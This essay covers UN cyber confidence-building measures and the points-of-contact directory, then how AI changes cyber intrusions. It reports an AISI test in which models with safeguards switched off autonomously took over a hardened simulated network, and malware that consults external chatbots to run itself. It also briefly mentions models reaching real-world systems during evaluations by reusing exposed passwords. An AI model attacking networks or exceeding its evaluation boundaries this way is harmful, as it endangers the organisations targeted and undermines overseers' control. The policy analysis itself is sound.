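The Global Mechanism will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired its first substantive session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) have no working group of their own. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) explains that one of the two thematic groups covers emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other covers the capacities states need to protect it. Several delegations want both groups to address CBMs when they first meet, from 7 to 11 December.

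The directory's membership has grown, though growth has slowed recently. It had passed 120 states by October 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), a notice for an event that the Russian government funded. In July 2026 Russia put the figure at 125, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, another automatic transcript. About a third of UN members have still not joined.

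Russia describes the directory as its own initiative but was the most openly dissatisfied with how it works. It complained that some states had listed people or organisations with no authority to cooperate, that technical contacts were not always available, and that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons. It wants a standard message template and wants states to receive ping-test results so they can fix what it called dead contacts. It also wants either a regular agenda item or a special group on the directory.

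Germany had the opposite complaint. Its cybersecurity agency had answered a request from "a certain state" and recommended involving a second authority, but that state kept sending identical messages. Germany called this an insincere use of the directory. The Russian and German statements may describe the same correspondence, but Germany did not name the sender.

The network is meant to help countries with few diplomats, but small states worry that it could bring more messages than they can handle. The Pacific Islands Forum asked members to use it proportionately, and Kiribati pointed out that every message takes up the time of the same small team that defends its computer networks. In Nauru, the same officials often handle cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy.

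Capacity-building, one of Dominioni's listed specialities, therefore matters more to the directory than his 2023 respondents suggested. In the 2026 chapter, he describes how delegations came to see training and resources as essential to taking part. Funding is less certain. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the OEWG left a proposed UN voluntary fund unresolved, and that many delegations, mainly from developing countries, want the new forum to put it into operation.

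### Whether voluntary measures are enough

Exchanging contacts requires much less agreement than adopting common principles for algorithmic warfare, which Fabio Rugge thought very unlikely in 2020. Two governments can disagree about international law and still share the address of a hacked server. But Rugge's scepticism applies to how they respond, because neither is obliged to answer honestly, or at all.

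Some governments think the remedy is binding law. Cuba told the July session that CBMs cannot by themselves guarantee the peaceful use of ICTs and are only a useful tool while no treaty exists. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, treats progress towards binding obligations as the forum's most important function. The United States opposes any suggestion that new obligations are needed. A treaty might not solve the original problem, because a state that now ignores messages could still claim under a treaty that it had found nothing on its servers.

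States also disagree about what the directory is for. Russia presents it as an alternative to public accusations, which it calls unsubstantiated. The United Kingdom says a state remains free to attribute an attack publicly, and may reasonably decide not to use the directory if the activity is clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign. Under that approach, a government that is sure but wrong about who attacked it could skip the contact when it most needs it. The European Union considers the directory useful mainly where governments have no other way to reach each other.

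Tonga made the best practical argument for confidence-building in the July debate. It said that after an attack on its health system, existing relationships with partners brought rapid help and later a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. Tonga credited years of contact among Pacific incident responders, so its example is evidence for trusted relationships rather than for the UN's directory. Tonga also counted the public attribution as a success, while Russia hopes the directory will replace accusations of that kind.

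The Dominican Republic, drawing on a ransomware crisis in its region, was more cautious. It called CBMs tools of preventive diplomacy that do not necessarily work in real time. Direct technical cooperation between states had been the key to the response, it said, and earlier confidence-building had made help easier to accept. It also asked for the directory's response figures to be shared among states. Dominioni had asked for data on the use of such directories three years earlier. Without such data, even supporters can't say how well this one works.

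Canada supported a second simulation exercise for autumn 2026. Exercises can reveal inboxes that nobody answers and staff who lack training, which seem to be the directory's easiest faults to fix. They are much less likely to change how hostile governments treat each other's messages. For now, the directory is probably most useful to small states dealing with criminals or an unfamiliar neighbour, and least useful in a confrontation between rival powers, where a misreading would be most dangerous.

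## Artificial intelligence in cyber operations and military affairs

When states adopted four more CBMs in their July 2024 report, they also noted that AI could create "new vectors and vulnerabilities" in ICT, which was true but too general to negotiate over. That December, Persi Paoli and Dominioni (2024) published *Exploring the AI–ICT Security Nexus*, a short brief that explains to diplomats how AI changes each stage of a cyber intrusion. The brief covers hackers and defenders, a different subject from Dominioni's 2020 chapter on rulers who use AI to watch their citizens.

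### The three zones

The brief sorts the steps of a break-in by where they happen relative to the network perimeter, the systems that separate an organisation's internal network from the internet.

The area outside the perimeter includes everything the organisation doesn't control. For a port, this includes its employees' social media profiles, its job adverts, and the criminal forums where people sell ready-made intrusion tools. An attacker can learn a lot from these without touching the port's network, and the port's security staff can watch the same forums for early signs of trouble. The perimeter consists of the firewalls, email filters and login systems that control who and what gets in. The area inside contains the servers, staff computers and data, along with monitoring systems and internal barriers that limit how far an intruder can move.

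Cloud services don't fit this picture well, because some lie outside the perimeter and others lie on it. The paper acknowledges this and does not cover the security of cloud services.

### Who gained most, and where, in 2024

Persi Paoli and Dominioni judged that AI was helping attackers most outside the perimeter, where gathering intelligence on a target had required a lot of manual work. Attackers' use of AI on the perimeter was growing quickly because of progress in generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Their use of AI was least developed inside the network, where malware that changes its behaviour in response to defenders was still mostly a future possibility.

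For defenders they reversed the order. AI helped them most inside and on the perimeter, and less outside it.

Both rankings depend largely on data. Anyone can collect public information about a port, but only the port has years of records of its own network traffic. Its defenders can train a system on those records to recognise normal traffic on a Friday evening and raise an alarm when a crane controller starts sending files abroad.

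The paper gave two reasons why attackers made so little use of AI inside a network. First, AI models need a lot of training data, and before a break-in an attacker may not have enough about that particular target. Second, malware that makes its own decisions would have to carry an entire AI model, and firewalls and intrusion detection systems would probably intercept something so large. The paper added that smaller models were becoming more capable and might remove this second limit.

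The argument about data was already the weaker one in 2024. It applies to systems that learn what is normal on one network, but a general-purpose language model is trained on a great deal of text about computers and can work out an unfamiliar network while operating in it. At the time, however, no model could do this reliably over a long attack.

### The UK test of December 2026

The best evidence on this point now comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of a test on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*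 (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No human helped the models. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

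AISI had reported the first model to finish an easier range only in April 2026. That range simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

The conditions of the Zero Energy test were generous to the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

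- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
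- An error in the setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

The missing security team is probably the most important of these for a real organisation, since a good team has a fair chance of noticing an intruder within 15 hours. The setup error matters more for judging the 2024 brief. It let the models skip part of the perimeter, so the test is weak evidence about AI's ability to get into a network and much better evidence about what it can do inside one, where Persi Paoli and Dominioni had thought attackers' use of AI was least developed.

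### What the test overtakes

The argument about data no longer holds. AISI gave the models only an objective, on a range they were attempting for the first time. According to Zorz, they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools. They did not need training data from the target, because they learned about the network while attacking it.

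AISI did not compare the zones, so it has not shown that AI now helps attackers more inside a network than outside. But a diplomat who learned from the brief that the inside was the safest part should no longer rely on that claim.

Zero Energy did not test the narrower point about malware that carries its own model. The models worked from a machine that AISI had attached to the network, so nobody had to get one past a firewall. Some malware has avoided the problem by using outside models. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that Cisco's threat researchers found and that runs without a human operator. It consults four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini, before choosing its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

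A large model may therefore still be hard to hide, but the claim that autonomous malware would have to carry one was wrong. Relying on outside services has risks for the attacker, since defenders may spot the traffic and the AI companies can close the accounts. These protections may weaken, because browsers now install small language models on ordinary computers and an intruder could use one that is already there, as Lucas (2026) points out in *Living off the Local Model*.

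Attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap open models with software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. AI made them faster and more persistent, and cut their costs. This fits another claim in the brief, that AI makes attacks easier for less skilled people, better than it fits the idea of malware that rewrites itself.

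### Whether defenders have kept their advantage

Persi Paoli and Dominioni called AI a "critical force multiplier" for defence and said where it helps defenders most, but did not claim that defenders would win overall. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has since argued that attackers benefit more. In September 2026 he wrote that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

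One likely cause is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's AI agent makes a mistake about a server, the attacker loses a few dollars and tries again. If a hospital's defensive agent wrongly classifies a server as infected and disconnects it, doctors may lose access to patient records. The hospital will want a person to approve such steps, which makes the defence slower than the attack. The 2024 brief is right that defenders have the advantage of better data, but that doesn't solve this problem.

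Zero Energy is inconclusive because nobody was defending the network. A test with an AI defender would be a better check on the brief.

The brief is described in its text as a "living document" to be updated as new trends emerge, but UNIDIR does not seem to have updated it. The publication's UNIDIR web page listed no later edition in August 2026, and UNIDIR's article *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (April 2026) still refers to the original framework. The three zones remain a good way to explain a break-in to someone with no technical training, but the passage on attackers inside the network needs rewriting.

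### Four proposals for diplomacy

The brief ends with four suggestions for states and for the companies, researchers and civil society groups that take part in UN discussions. Persi Paoli and Dominioni present them as themes to discuss and leave a detailed assessment to later UNIDIR research.

The first is to connect the debate on AI and international law with the debate on ICT security and international law, and look for problems specific to AI. One might be who is responsible when a state's software agent attacks a hospital that no official chose as a target.

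They also want states to look at how AI makes the existing norms harder to follow and how it could help states follow them. For example, states have agreed not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. That is harder to honour when an attacker can rent computing power in a dozen countries for an afternoon. But AI could also help a small state find compromised machines on its territory.

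In their proposal on capacity-building, states need help dealing with AI as a threat, but AI might also make up for some of the specialists they lack. This could matter a great deal to a country as small as Nauru.

The remaining proposal is closest to Dominioni's own field. He and Persi Paoli suggest exploring how existing confidence-building measures, combined with others designed for AI, could support transparency and trust.

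Events since then suggest what such a combination might look like, though these examples are inferences and do not come from the paper. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If a model did this to another country's foreign ministry, the ministry would see an intrusion from abroad, and only the company would know it was an accident. If the company told its own government, that government could pass on the explanation through the points of contact directory. An AI-specific measure could therefore require each state to name an office to which its AI companies report such accidents. This would be a modest addition, and easier for states to accept than the dedicated company contacts they declined to adopt in the OEWG.

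Existing measures would also have to become faster. The directory's ping test gives contacts 24 hours to reply. GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished with Zero Energy within that time, so a contact could pass the test and still reply after the intruder had taken everything.

It is less clear where states would negotiate any of this. In its April article, UNIDIR says that governance of AI in ICT security does not clearly fit the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour. The 2024 proposals match every part of that framework except the one on threats, so they evidently treat it as an adequate starting point. This is probably right, because the alternative is a new negotiation, and states took more than a decade to agree on a list of contacts. The Global Mechanism has no working group on AI, but delegations can raise the subject in the group on threats to critical infrastructure.

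### Dominioni's part in UNIDIR's work on military AI

Military AI includes software that picks out possible targets in drone footage, advises commanders, or steers uncrewed vehicles. Ioana Puscas leads UNIDIR's research on confidence-building in this field, and Dominioni's documented part in it is small. In the acknowledgements of *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) thanks him and another colleague, Sarah Grand-Clement, "for advice during the research process". She doesn't say what he advised her on, but a reasonable guess is that he drew on his experience with cyber confidence-building measures, since he published his study of contact directories the same year.

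Dominioni has no known studies, articles or talks on military AI. The 2024 brief is about hacking, though it mentions military information as one kind of data that an organisation may keep inside its network.

Puscas's project has produced three main publications. She began with a framing paper on what CBMs for AI might involve. Her 2023 study covers the risks that such measures would have to address. Some of these risks are technical, such as systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that an enemy can deceive. Others concern relations between states, where AI could contribute to miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Her 2024 report covers multilateral views of the subject.

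Puscas therefore studied the dangers before turning to how states might respond. Diplomats in the OEWG worked in nearly the opposite order, agreeing to create a directory and deciding later how to use it. Studying the dangers first makes it more likely that a measure will fit a real one, but the OEWG's approach has the advantage of having produced a directory.

### What the cyber directory could offer military AI

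Dominioni has published no comparison of the two fields, so the conclusions drawn here from his cyber research are inferences. A directory might help if, for example, an uncrewed patrol boat crosses a maritime border and the neighbouring navy has to decide whether to sink it. If an officer there can use the directory to reach the boat's owners and learn that its navigation has failed and they are recalling it, the navy has a reason to wait.

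Much of Dominioni's practical advice, such as listing an office rather than a named person and testing the contacts regularly, would apply here with little change. It would also make sense to pair a policy contact with a technical one, so that an engineer can explain a navigation fault and a diplomat can give assurance that it wasn't deliberate. States could also share their policies on military AI, such as when a human must approve a strike, just as the cyber CBMs ask them to share ICT strategies.

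Other features would carry over less well. The cyber directory helps mainly when a victim doesn't know who attacked it. The owner of a patrol boat is usually obvious, and the doubt is whether anyone meant it to cross the border, which is harder to resolve over the phone. After a cyber incident, technicians can exchange server logs and check them, at least in part, against their own. But a navy is unlikely to hand over the software that steers its boats, and its engineers may not know why the system behaved as it did.

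Engineers who build military AI also lack the working relationships that Tonga valued among incident responders. They have much less contact with their counterparts abroad, and their governments generally want to keep that contact limited. A proposal for transparency about states' own cyber capabilities failed in the OEWG, and a similar proposal for weapons would probably fare worse.

A cyber directory becomes more useful with every state that joins, because an attack can pass through servers anywhere. An agreement on military AI would address much of the danger even if only the few states with the most advanced forces joined, but these include the rival powers that have found the cyber directory least useful in dealing with one another.

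Dominioni's finding about anchoring suggests a way around some of these problems. Several rival armed forces already have hotlines for incidents at sea or in the air. Adding a procedure for malfunctioning AI systems to one of these would require much less agreement than creating a new global directory, and could be ready sooner.
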